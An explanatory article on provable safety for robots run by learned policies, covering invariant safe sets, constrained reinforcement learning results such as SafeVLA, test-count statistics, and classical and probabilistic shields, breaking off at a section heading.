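# Safety guarantees for robots from hybrid symbolic and neural architectures

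## What a safety guarantee for a robot states

A safety guarantee for a robot is a mathematical statement that the robot will stay out of certain states, such as being in contact with a person while moving, as long as specified assumptions about the robot and its surroundings hold. Control engineers have long proved such statements about robots that follow hand-written equations, but they are harder to prove for the neural networks that now run many robots. One response is a hybrid architecture, which combines the network with a component that follows explicit rules, logic or equations. That component plans for the network, checks it or takes over from it, and the proof applies to the combined system.

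### Learned policies and where a symbolic component can sit

A learned policy is a neural network that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. The most general ones are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. In the usual design, described by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a visual encoder turns the images into numerical features, a large language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands such as joint torques or gripper movements.

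Most VLAs learn by imitation. People steer robots through many tasks, and training adjusts the network to minimise

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l),

averaged over the demonstrations. Here π is the probability that the network gives to the demonstrator's action aₜ at step t, given the observations o₁…oₜ so far and the instruction l. Harm appears nowhere in the formula. The network learns to avoid a collision only in so far as the demonstrators avoided one in situations like the one at hand.

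Such networks are replacing software that engineers could read. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the Californian humanoid maker Figure, describes one network that links every sensor to every actuator, with a learned whole-body controller in place of 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The company later reported that its robots completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). Failing to finish folding a towel is harmless, but a policy that fails in 44% of trials in new homes gives little reason to assume that it will reliably keep clear of the people who live there.

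Engineers can attach a symbolic component to a learned policy in four places.

A symbolic planner can choose the steps that a learned policy carries out. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) works through the example of a screw-fastening cell. The planner looks up the torque limit for the hole's thread size and material (0.6 newton-metres), splits the job into picking, aligning, inserting, tightening and verifying, and releases only sequences that satisfy the stored rules. Learned skills still produce the movement within each step. This kind of planner fits naturally into humanoids, because many already run in layers. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common stack as a vision-language model that interprets the scene, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that issues commands and a controller that moves the body.

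A guard is a component that checks, changes or replaces actions while the robot runs. A filtering guard inspects each of the policy's actions before it reaches the motors. One type, a shield, uses a finite model of the situation to permit only actions that leave the robot able to stay safe. Another, a barrier filter, changes the action as little as possible to satisfy a condition on a barrier function, a function of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge.

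A simple, trusted controller can serve as a fallback. The learned policy acts freely until the robot is about to leave the region where that controller could still keep it safe, and then the controller takes over. This approach differs little from filtering, and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) treats three methods of this type as safety filters that differ mainly in when they stay inactive.

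Or it can constrain the policy during training, through a penalty or rule that shapes what the network learns, and then nothing intervenes at run time. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Penalties let the network trade safety against other goals, and alone they guarantee nothing about future inputs. The theorems in the rest of this section are therefore mostly about planners, filters and fallbacks.

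### The braking robot

A robot rolls in a straight line towards an obstacle at 1.5 m/s, a walking pace, and can brake at 3 m/s². It needs v²/2a = 2.25/6 = 0.375 m to stop.

The state is the set of quantities that matter for the question, here the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. The environment model describes how the state can change. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes it as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where the next state depends on the present state x, the command u and an uncontrolled disturbance w, such as a slippery patch. The unsafe set contains the states that the designers have declared the robot must never reach, here every state in which d is zero.

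A robot that avoids the unsafe set only one step at a time can still reach a state from which it cannot avoid entering that set. At 0.3 m and 1.5 m/s, for example, the robot has touched nothing, but no command can prevent the collision. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Proofs therefore use a smaller region, the invariant safe set, which contains only states from which the robot can always stay in the set. For the braking robot, it is the set of states with d > v²/2a.

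The proof uses the margin m = d − v²/2a. Under full braking, the distance d shrinks at rate v. The speed falls at rate a, so the stopping distance v²/2a also shrinks at rate v, and m stays constant until the robot stops. A robot that brakes from inside the set therefore stays inside it. There, d exceeds v²/2a, which is never negative, so d never reaches zero.

A real controller decides only at intervals, so its guard must require a larger gap. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) let the robot brake at any time but accelerate only if the gap exceeds the distance it may travel before the next decision plus the distance it would then need to stop, including the effect of any speed gained. Suppose the robot decides every 0.1 s and can accelerate at 3 m/s². In the worst case it travels 0.165 m and reaches 1.8 m/s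 before it can react, then needs 0.54 m to stop. The guard must therefore block acceleration at any gap of 0.705 m or less, almost twice the bare stopping distance. They used a theorem prover, which checks each step by computer, to prove the general version for curved paths and all values of speed, braking power and delay.

### Safety, liveness and the specification

A specification formally states what a robot must and must not do, for example "never touch the obstacle". Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, such as "never enter the room while a person is in it".

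Such rules come in two basic types. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the difference precise. If a run of the system violates a safety property, there is a point in the run after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property has no such point, because some continuation could always still satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of a run is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Bring the cup without touching anyone" combines the liveness property that the robot eventually brings the cup with the safety property that it never touches anyone. Adding a deadline to a liveness property can turn it into a safety property. "Reach the charger within ten minutes" is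 a safety property because a robot that has not arrived after ten minutes can no longer satisfy it.

A safety proof relies on an invariant, such as the braking robot's constant margin, while a liveness proof shows that the robot keeps getting closer to its goal. Guards mostly enforce safety, because a guard has information only about the past and can block only a violation that happens at a definite moment. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies every rule against collisions, so a safety theorem has little practical value unless someone also shows that the robot can still work. Mitsch and colleagues showed this for their controller by proving that it can reach waypoints and cross intersections.

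### Four strengths of claim

"Provably safe" can stand for claims of very different force.

An absolute claim covers every permitted run. Brunke and colleagues write each constraint as a function c of the state, command and disturbance. The claim is then that c ≤ 0 at every step, for every disturbance the model allows. The braking theorem has this form.

A bounded-probability claim is that the constraint holds with at least some probability p. The strength of the claim depends on whether p applies to one step or to a whole run. A guard that makes ten decisions a second, each correct with probability 0.99999, makes 36,000 decisions in an hour. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in that hour is about 30%.

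A bounded-average-cost claim limits the expected total of violations per run. A ceiling of 0.01 collisions per run allows an average of one collision in every hundred runs, even if all the collisions happen in the same household. Brunke and colleagues place this claim in the lowest of their three safety levels, alongside penalties that only encourage good behaviour. The word "constraint" appears in all three levels, so the claim is easy to mistake for a stronger one.

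Statistical evidence comes from tests rather than from a proof about a model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper that argues for proofs, gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one may infer that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By standard statistics, however, a million miles without an intervention rule out only rates above about three per million miles at 95% confidence. The inference also fails when conditions change, for instance when human drivers grow more aggressive around cars they have learned to trust.

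Unlike proofs, tests have the advantage of running on the real machine in a real place. Mitsch and colleagues note that testing can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain, while verification covers every behaviour of the model but cannot show that the model is realistic.

### The common theorem and its five premises

Guarantees for hybrid architectures use different mathematics but share a form. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* lists the components as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that connects them. For a robot with a guard, the theorem is roughly that if the robot starts in the invariant safe set and the guard vets every action, then the robot never enters the unsafe set, under any behaviour that the environment model allows and any action that the learned policy might propose.

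The phrase about the policy explains the guarantee's appeal, which is that nobody has to inspect or understand the network. In the braking example, the proof covers any program that respects the distance test, whether an engineer wrote it or a VLA learned it. Instead, someone has to show that five premises hold.

1. The environment model covers what really happens. The example assumes braking at 3 m/s² and an obstacle that stands still. On a wet floor that allows only 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.75 m to stop. If the obstacle is a person who walks towards it at 1 m/s, the formula that Mitsch and colleagues derive for moving obstacles raises the required gap from 0.705 m to about 1.4 m.

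2. The perceived state is right within a stated error. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 0.2 m, the guard adds 0.2 m and the proof survives. No margin of this kind helps with a person whom the detector misses altogether. Much of the theory sets the matter aside: Brunke and colleagues assume direct, possibly noisy, measurements of the state and leave its estimation out of their review.

3. The unsafe set contains the harms that matter. Mitsch and colleagues prove several versions of "no collision". In the one they call passive safety, the robot must not hit anything while it moves, and a robot that halts in the path of a running person complies. A stricter version also obliges it to leave others room to stop. Neither covers a robot that keeps its distance and spills hot oil.

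4. A safe action always exists. For a wheeled robot on a level floor, braking is available in every state of the invariant set. A drone in flight or a humanoid in mid-stride has nothing so simple.

5. The guard runs correctly and on time. If its computer stalls for half a second, a robot at 1.5 m/s covers 0.75 m before braking begins. Mitsch and colleagues point out that without an upper limit on reaction time their robot would not be safe at all, since its controller might never run. Many VLAs commit to a short sequence of actions from a single observation, so the guard has to run faster than the policy it supervises.

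When a premise fails, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the robot. Designers can't secure the premises one at a time, because making one more likely to hold can make another harder to satisfy. A more cautious environment model is more likely to cover reality, but it shrinks the invariant safe set. If the model allows for a person who runs at 5 m/s, the same formula gives a minimum gap of about 4.2 m, which is more than many kitchens have, so the guarantee would hold for a robot that hardly moves.

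### How much weight the guarantee can bear

Researchers disagree about whether a theorem with such premises should be the foundation of robot safety or one support among several.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) take the strongest position in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*. They argue that a language model that checks its own plans is an unreliable system supervising itself, and that "true safety cannot emerge from within a probabilistic system". They say safety needs an independent basis in formal, symbolic rules. In their design, a logic engine checks each household plan before the robot acts and returns the reason for any rejection. Wickramarachchi and colleagues, writing from the engineering firm Bosch, add the practical argument that many VLA systems offer few ways to write down what the robot must not do, let alone audit it. They themselves claim only that plans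 are machine-checkable "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions".

Marra and colleagues, who specialise in combining logic with neural networks, stress that a guarantee is relative to a formal specification. It protects people only if the specification captures what they meant and the network's symbols mean what the specification assumes. They cite a driving network that learns to represent pedestrians as red lights. The car stops for both, so its behaviour looks right. The error appears when engineers reuse those symbols in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian.

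Other critics doubt the whole approach. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to the complete symbolic rules that a strong proof would need, and that even with such rules, software could not measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that when a proof relies on a world model, someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the effort on listing the threats directly.

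*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains a partial answer to Dickson's objection. A world model need only be adequate for the specification, not complete, and writing it down lets people audit the designers' assumptions and monitor them while the system runs. The paper cites civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The braking robot supports this answer because its model has only a few parameters, which an engineer can measure on the actual floor. Dickson's objection is stronger against a rule such as "never harm a person", because nobody has a comparable model for it.

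One argument for training and testing is that neither requires a formal model of the world. In *HazardArena* (2026), teaching a VLA to refuse dangerous tasks cut its success rate on them from 0.33 to 0.04, so it still sometimes completed them, while its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 0.36. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, treat scenario-based testing as a primary means of assurance and expect real deployments to break assumptions made at design time. They want to combine testing, modular proofs and run-time guards, and to use the findings from each to inform the others.

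The disagreement is largely about how independent the formal component is of learned models. In the system of Wu and colleagues, the logic engine is deterministic, but the facts it uses, such as whether a pot is metal or a surface is hot, come from vision-language models that label the camera images. If a label is wrong, the engine can apply its rules correctly and still produce an unsafe plan. The braking guard needs only a distance and a speed, which a laser scanner and wheel sensors can supply without any learned model, but this independence limits it to preventing far fewer kinds of harm.

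## What safety training delivers without an enforcing layer

A guard takes work to build and limits what the robot can do. It is easier to train the policy to behave safely and then run it alone, and a hybrid architecture is worth building only if it does better than that. Learning from demonstrations involves no measure of harm, so researchers who want one usually turn to reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions, mostly in a simulator, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

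### Reward with a limit on cost

The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and two running scores. The reward r measures progress on the task. The cost c measures harm, for instance one unit per collision. The designers choose a limit d, and training looks for the policy π that solves

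maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

E is the average over all runs of the policy, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. The discount factor γ is slightly below one, so later events count for less.

Exact solutions exist for small problems, but Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that they become intractable somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states. A robot that works from camera images has vastly more. Engineers therefore often use the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price λ on each unit of cost. Write J_r for the expected reward and J_c for the expected cost. The method works with the single quantity

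L(π, λ) = J_r − λ(J_c − d)

and alternates between two updates. First it holds λ fixed and adjusts the policy slightly to increase L. Then it measures the policy's average cost and adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the cost is above the limit, falls while it is below, and never becomes negative.

Suppose the limit is 2.3 collisions per run, the step size η is 0.035 and the policy collides 12 times per run. Each update then adds 0.035 × 9.7, or about 0.34, to the penalty per collision. After ten updates at that collision rate, each collision cancels 3.4 units of reward, and the policy begins to gain from detours that used to waste time. The penalty stops rising once the average falls to 2.3 collisions. Designers don't have to guess how much reward to deduct for each collision, as they would with a fixed penalty.

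### What an average permits

A limit on expected cost does little to restrict the worst run. Suppose the limit is one unit per run, and the designers count a light bump as one unit and pulling over a loaded shelf as 1,000. Policy A bumps into the furniture once in every run. Policy B pulls over a shelf in one run out of 1,000 and has no accidents in the rest. Both average one unit per run and satisfy the constraint, so if B finishes its tasks faster, training will favour it. A fleet of 1,000 robots using B, each making ten runs a day, would pull over about ten shelves daily. If the designers count every violation as one unit whatever its severity, the limit even allows a fallen shelf in every run.

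Discounting is another weakness of safety training because it gives later violations less weight. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Goodall and colleagues point out that a policy can therefore reduce its discounted cost by delaying violations without preventing them.

A stricter alternative, conditional value at risk, limits the average cost of the worst runs. Over the worst 0.1% of runs, that average is 1 for A and 1,000 for B, so this measure separates them. But training would need many thousands of runs to estimate it, because so few contain the disaster.

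Even the bound on the average holds only once training has converged, and only in the kinds of scene used in training. Goodall and colleagues warn that before convergence, Lagrangian methods often violate the constraint heavily, as updates move the policy back and forth across the limit. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they rule out training this way around people. *SafeDojo* (2026) avoids some of the danger by training a VLA inside a learned video model that predicts future safety costs. A shield can also block unsafe actions while a policy learns.

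Once training ends, the penalty weight λ is no longer used and nothing enforces the limit. *VLSA* (2025) gives this as its main objection to safety training.

### Constrained training of a VLA

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe *SafeVLA* as the first systematic attempt to apply constrained learning to VLAs. They started with SPOC, a policy trained by imitation on household tasks, and trained it further in simulation, drawing on 150,000 computer-generated interiors. Five coded rules determine when the robot incurs a cost of one. They cover collisions in tight corners, collisions with objects the robot saw earlier but no longer sees, damage to fragile items near the target, toppling precariously balanced objects, and contact with dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The rules rely on the simulator's exact record of every object, which a real robot does not have.

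Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of the cost that remained under FLaRe, an earlier method that trains the same starting policy for task success alone. They also tested a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for harm. Each entry below gives the success rate and the average number of violations per run, in houses not used in training.

| Task | Reward only (FLaRe) | Fixed penalty | Constrained (SafeVLA) |
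|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Total violations across the three tasks fell by 84% compared with FLaRe, and success rose slightly. The choice of training scenes contributed a good deal to this. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in plain single rooms without the built-in hazards, the finding task produced 5.0 violations per run, more than under the fixed penalty. The policy also stayed comparatively safe on deliberately impossible tasks, averaging 2.2 violations against 71.7 for FLaRe.

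These are large improvements, but eight violations per fetching run is still far from zero. In the finding task, the average cost usually took about a million training steps to fall below the limit, which is more than 1,600 runs of at most 600 steps each.

The limit also failed to hold when the scenery changed. For the finding task, the limit was about 2.3, but the average rose to 2.5 with new lighting, 3.0 with new object materials, 3.1 with new wall and floor colours, and 3.2 with all three. Zhang and colleagues present these results as evidence of robustness. That is fair as a comparison between policies, since even the highest figure is about a quarter of FLaRe's in familiar scenes. But all four averages exceed the limit that the training was meant to enforce, and a deployed robot would have no way to detect this.

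Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, tried to overcome the weakness of averages while still relying on training alone. Despite the name, their robot runs without a shield. They train a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the worst moment that lies ahead under the best available behaviour:

V(s) = max over policies of min over t of γᵗ ℓ(sₜ).

The margin ℓ is positive in safe states and negative in states that violate the constraint. If V is negative in a state, every policy starting there eventually violates the constraint, so an exact V would identify the largest possible invariant safe set. Training optimizes only for reward in states where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only for a return to safety in all other states.

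In a simulated tabletop reaching task, this reduced the average cost from SafeVLA's 13.4 to 3.5 and raised the share of runs that reached the goal without any violation from 34% to 45%. The critic is itself a learned estimate, so Tayal and Nambi report measured safety and claim no guarantee. They add that the critic needs ample experience near the edge of the safe region, which is hard to collect where unsafe events are very rare. The critic is therefore likely to predict the rarest accidents least accurately.

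### Better demonstrations

Safer demonstrations can also make imitation learning safer. For *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced 19,664 collision-free demonstrations in simulation. People marked a few key poses for each task, and a motion planner computed paths around the obstacles. The researchers varied the layouts, textures, lighting, camera positions and starting poses. They then trained eight VLAs on the demonstrations and counted any run with a safety violation as a failure.

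Demonstrations of this kind greatly reduced collisions. In a control test, π0.5, the strongest of the eight, collided in 76% of runs without any task-specific training and in 60% after training on demonstrations without obstacles. After training on the safety data, it collided in 2.7% of runs among familiar tabletop obstacles and in 10% when it had to avoid unfamiliar objects held in unfamiliar hand positions. With the obstacles removed, it moved straight to its target, so it had not simply memorised the detours.

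Adding more of the same data helped less. With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50, π0.5's collision rate in the unfamiliar hand-avoidance scenes fell from 12.7% to 10.0%. If each rate comes from the benchmark's usual 150 runs, the difference is four collisions, which could easily be due to chance. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, improved more clearly, from 20.0% to 11.7%. The motion planner, which was given exact information about the scene, never collided and succeeded in 87% of runs, compared with 51% for π0.5.

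Varied training data protected the policy against some changes more than others. Image noise or unfamiliar objects raised π0.5's collision rate on the tabletop only from 2.7% to 3.3%, but rearranging the objects raised it to 6.3%. Cui and colleagues also found that many of the remaining failures involved no collision. The robot wavered until time ran out or cleanly grasped the wrong object.

Researchers can also train a policy on its own runs. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to SafeVLA, checked existing VLAs against limits on contact force, tilting and the displacement of nearby objects. Fifteen policies with success rates above 90% in tabletop tasks still broke a limit in 18–28% of runs. The limits are strict, since pushing a nearby object more than 5 mm counts as a violation. Fan and colleagues then collected 607 pairs of successful runs by π0.5, each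 with one safe and one unsafe run, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Its share of unsafe runs fell from 15.0% to 9.2%, and its success rate slipped from 99.5% to 98.7%.

### What a clean test record proves

The evidence for safety training comes from tests, and the number of test runs limits how low a failure rate they can establish, however good the training becomes. Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pn reaches 3.0, so n runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n.

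Zhang and colleagues report that their training eliminated test runs with a cost above 10. Their largest test set contains 200 tasks, so the true share of such runs could be as high as 1.5% even if none occurred in that set.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. It takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show that such failures occur less than once per million hours, which is roughly the level industrial standards require of a robot's safety functions. Running around the clock, one robot would need 342 years and a thousand robots would need about four months. If one failure occurs, the requirement grows to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining produces a different policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again. A thousand identical robots in similar buildings also provide less evidence than the same number of hours from independent trials, because one unfamiliar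 situation can make them all fail. Simulated hours are easy to accumulate, but they measure how the policy performs in the simulator.

This is not yet the main obstacle for today's VLAs, because the violation rates in these studies are high enough for ordinary tests to measure. If a policy collides in 10% of runs, 30 runs will reveal at least one collision with 96% probability. The measured rates already show that training alone has not made the policies dependable. The 3/n rule will matter more as the policies improve, because no practical test can distinguish a policy that fails once in a million hours from one that fails once in ten thousand.

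### The case for training

The case for safety training is strongest where nobody has formalised the harm, because training needs no model of the world. Teaching a robot to protect a shelf of ornaments requires only a signal that something went wrong. Tayal and Nambi use only a single yes-or-no label for each run. In their method, a vision-language model scores individual camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre, and a simple statistical fit calibrates these scores against the labels.

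It is less certain that training protects against harms nobody anticipated. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to find new types of unsafe behaviour in records of robot runs, and it proposed categories such as hitting walls and spinning on the spot. SafeVLA had 0.5 violations per run in these categories, against 11.1 for FLaRe, although its training had never used them. However, the original five rules already covered at least 95% of the violations in each new category, so the policy was mostly avoiding mistakes it had already been trained to avoid.

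Safety training also helps a robot that needs a guard, because the guard has to intervene less often. If a guard had to step in once for each violation in SafeVLA's finding task, it would interrupt the reward-only policy about twelve times per run and the constrained policy about twice. Each interruption can stall the task or put the robot in a situation its training did not cover. A policy that seldom approaches the edge of the invariant safe set also loses less performance when engineers widen the guard's margins to allow for poor sensors or slippery floors.

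## Shields that block unsafe actions

Safety training makes harmful actions rarer, whereas a shield prevents the robot from taking them. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a finite model of the robot and its surroundings. Shields were introduced in 2015 to correct the output of conventional control software. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then applied them to learning agents, so that a safety rule holds from the first training step, however slowly the learning converges. The method assumes that the model is correct and that the state is read correctly at every step.

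### Marking the dangerous states

The computation treats the robot's surroundings as an opponent in a game. In each round the robot chooses an action, and the environment then chooses among the outcomes that the model allows, such as a gust of wind or a step by a passer-by. The robot loses if it ever enters the unsafe set. Könighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to find every state from which the opponent can force a loss. The procedure starts with the unsafe set U and enlarges it in passes:

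W₀ = U

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∪ {s : for every action, some response of the environment leads from s into Wᵢ}

Each pass marks the states in which the opponent can respond to every available action by forcing a move into an already marked state. The computation stops when a pass marks no new states, which must happen because the model is finite. The unmarked states form the invariant safe set. In those states, the shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to an unmarked state.

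A grid version of the braking robot illustrates the passes. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the number of free cells ahead and v is the speed in cells per step, at most four. In each step the robot changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, then moves forward by the new speed. It crashes if the new speed is greater than d. The obstacle stands still, so the opponent has no choices for now.

The first pass marks the states in which even braking causes an immediate crash. For example, it marks (d=0, v=2) because braking only slows the robot to a speed of 1, and there is no free cell to move into. The second pass marks (d=2, v=3). Braking there moves the robot two cells without a crash but leaves it in (d=0, v=2), which the first pass marked, and both other actions cause an immediate crash. The table shows which pass marks each state.

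| Speed | d=0 | d=1 | d=2 | d=3 | d=4 | d=5 | d=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v=1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| v=2 | 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| v=3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| v=4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | safe |

A fourth pass changes nothing. A direct calculation gives the same result. A robot that brakes from speed v still travels (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 1 = v(v−1)/2 cells, so a state is safe exactly when d ≥ v(v−1)/2.

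Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at (d=3, v=2). The robot would move three cells without hitting anything, but the shield blocks the action because the robot would end up in (d=0, v=3), where it will crash whatever the policy does next. The shield allows the robot to hold its speed, which leads to (d=1, v=2), or to brake, which leads to (d=2, v=1).

The opponent matters once the obstacle can move. If the obstacle is a person who can step one cell towards the robot each round, and only contact while the robot is moving counts as a collision, then at speed 3 the robot needs five free cells instead of three. At (d=3, v=2), the shield permits only braking, even if almost every passer-by would stand still, because the game contains no probabilities.

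Every unmarked state has at least one permitted action, since otherwise another pass would have marked it. A robot that starts in an unmarked state and takes only permitted actions therefore never enters the unsafe set, whatever actions its policy selects. The shield blocks only actions after which the opponent could force a violation, so it never interferes with a policy that would stay safe against every possible opponent.

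Rules about order and time need memory, which engineers add to the state. For example, "return to the charger within ten steps" needs a counter with eleven values, which makes the model up to eleven times as large. A shield cannot enforce a liveness rule such as "eventually reach the customer" in the same way. But Könighofer and colleagues note that it can at least keep a drone out of states from which it can no longer succeed, such as those with too little battery left for the trip.

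### Why small permitted risks add up

A shield may have no safe action to permit against a worst-case opponent. For example, a drone cannot rule out that another aircraft will fly erratically and hit it. Engineers model such cases as Markov decision processes and accept a small risk.

The probabilistic shield that Könighofer and colleagues describe has two settings, a horizon of h steps and a threshold ε. It first computes the lowest achievable probability m of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps:

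mₕ(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) mₕ₋₁(s′).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The value of m is 1 in unsafe states, and with no steps left it is 0 in all other states. The shield permits an action if the sum for that action is at most ε. The shield needs a finite horizon h because a fault with any fixed chance per step will almost certainly occur if the robot runs long enough. Designers might set h to the length of a mission or the life of the battery.

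This test assumes that the robot will behave as safely as possible after the action, but nothing forces the policy to do so. Suppose a delivery robot can choose at every step between a safe route and a shortcut with a 6% risk of collision, and the threshold ε is 10%. The shield calculates a 6% risk for taking the shortcut now and the safe route from then on, so it permits the shortcut, and the result is the same at every later step. A policy that takes the shortcut four times has about a 22% chance of collision (1 − 0.94⁴), and one that takes it twenty times has a 71% chance, both far above the threshold even though the shield permitted every action.

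Könighofer and colleagues use a similar example and accept the weakness. They argue that a shield that counts past risks is hard to compute and tends to be too cautious, because it restricts a robot even for risks that turned out well. Forbidding every risky action can leave a robot with no permitted actions.

The weakness also appears outside contrived examples. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested a shield that judges each action by how much it raises the lowest achievable risk. In a simulated power-management task, an agent trained without regard to safety reached a bad state with probability 47.9%, against a limit of 1%. With the shield added, the probability was still 47.9%, because the shield blocked almost no actions.

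They also proved that no shield can fully repair this. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a careful route and a reckless route that is certain to break something, and the limit on the probability of breakage is 50%. A policy that is reckless in only one room meets the limit, but one that is reckless in both breaks something every time. When the robot is in the first room and proposes the reckless route, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second. If the shield blocks the route, it interferes with policies that are reckless only in that room, which are acceptable. If it permits the reckless route in both rooms, a policy that takes both exceeds the limit. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which a shield must either be unsafe or block some acceptable policies. The classical shield avoids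 this problem only because its limit is zero.

### A risk budget for the whole run

One way out is to make the policy declare in advance how it will spread its risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach to each state a number q, the probability of harm that the policy may still incur from there. At the start, q equals the limit for the whole run. When the policy chooses an action, it must also assign an allowance q′ to each state that might follow. The shield accepts the choice only if

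Σ P(s′ | s, a) q′(s′) ≤ q and q′(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′,

where β(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′. The allowances must average out to no more than the present budget, and none may promise more safety than the robot can achieve.

In the shortcut example, the robot starts with a risk budget of q = 0.10. A collision has β = 1, so taking the shortcut requires 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × q′ ≤ 0.10, which leaves at most q′ = 0.043. A second shortcut would need 0.06, so the shield blocks it. A robot that stays on the safe route keeps its full budget of 0.10. The budget also resolves the two-room example, because the policy must divide its 50% between the rooms before the coin lands, for instance as 100% in one and 0% in the other.

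Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy trained in this way respects the limit both during and after training. In their simulated tasks, these policies also earned clearly more reward than those trained by the Lagrangian method. However, learning was much slower in a task where the direct route ran through lava and the agent had to discover a detour.

In *SC²*, a follow-up at the KR conference in July 2026, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) extended the idea to rules about risk that contain other rules about risk. They tested a rule requiring at least a 90% chance that the agent always stays in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of never reaching an unsafe state. They suggest interpreting the states that fail the 60% condition as those in which a person should take over. The rules come from a logic that Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli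 (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, designed so that a global requirement can be broken down into conditions on single steps.

SC² has two theorems, which show that the rule holds throughout training and that the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that satisfies the rule. The four test environments were a streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and two sizes of Pacman, so none involved a robot. The experiments report only reward, so the safety claim rests on the proof, which requires exact transition probabilities.

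Such a budget also requires a policy that outputs allowances along with its actions, and ready-made policies do not. The shields that Heck and colleagues built work with any policy. They start by permitting only the least risky actions, then go through a log of the policy's decisions, permitting each one only if the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow still respects the limit. The shield can also grow while the robot is in service, but only between runs, because changing it during a run breaks the guarantee.

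They compared these shields in a simulated drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, using an agent trained without regard to safety.

| Shield | Probability of harm | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| Classical, no avoidable risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Judges each step separately | 24.0% | practically all |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built while running | 16.0% | 53.8% |

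The classical shield blocked about four in five of the agent's actions, which an absolute guarantee requires in this task. The shield built from a log used its whole allowance and permitted three times as many actions. It needs plenty of data, since most of the shields took about 40,000 construction steps to approach their final permissiveness. Even the slowest version handled about 700 queries a second, which is fast enough for a robot.

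### Before or after the policy chooses

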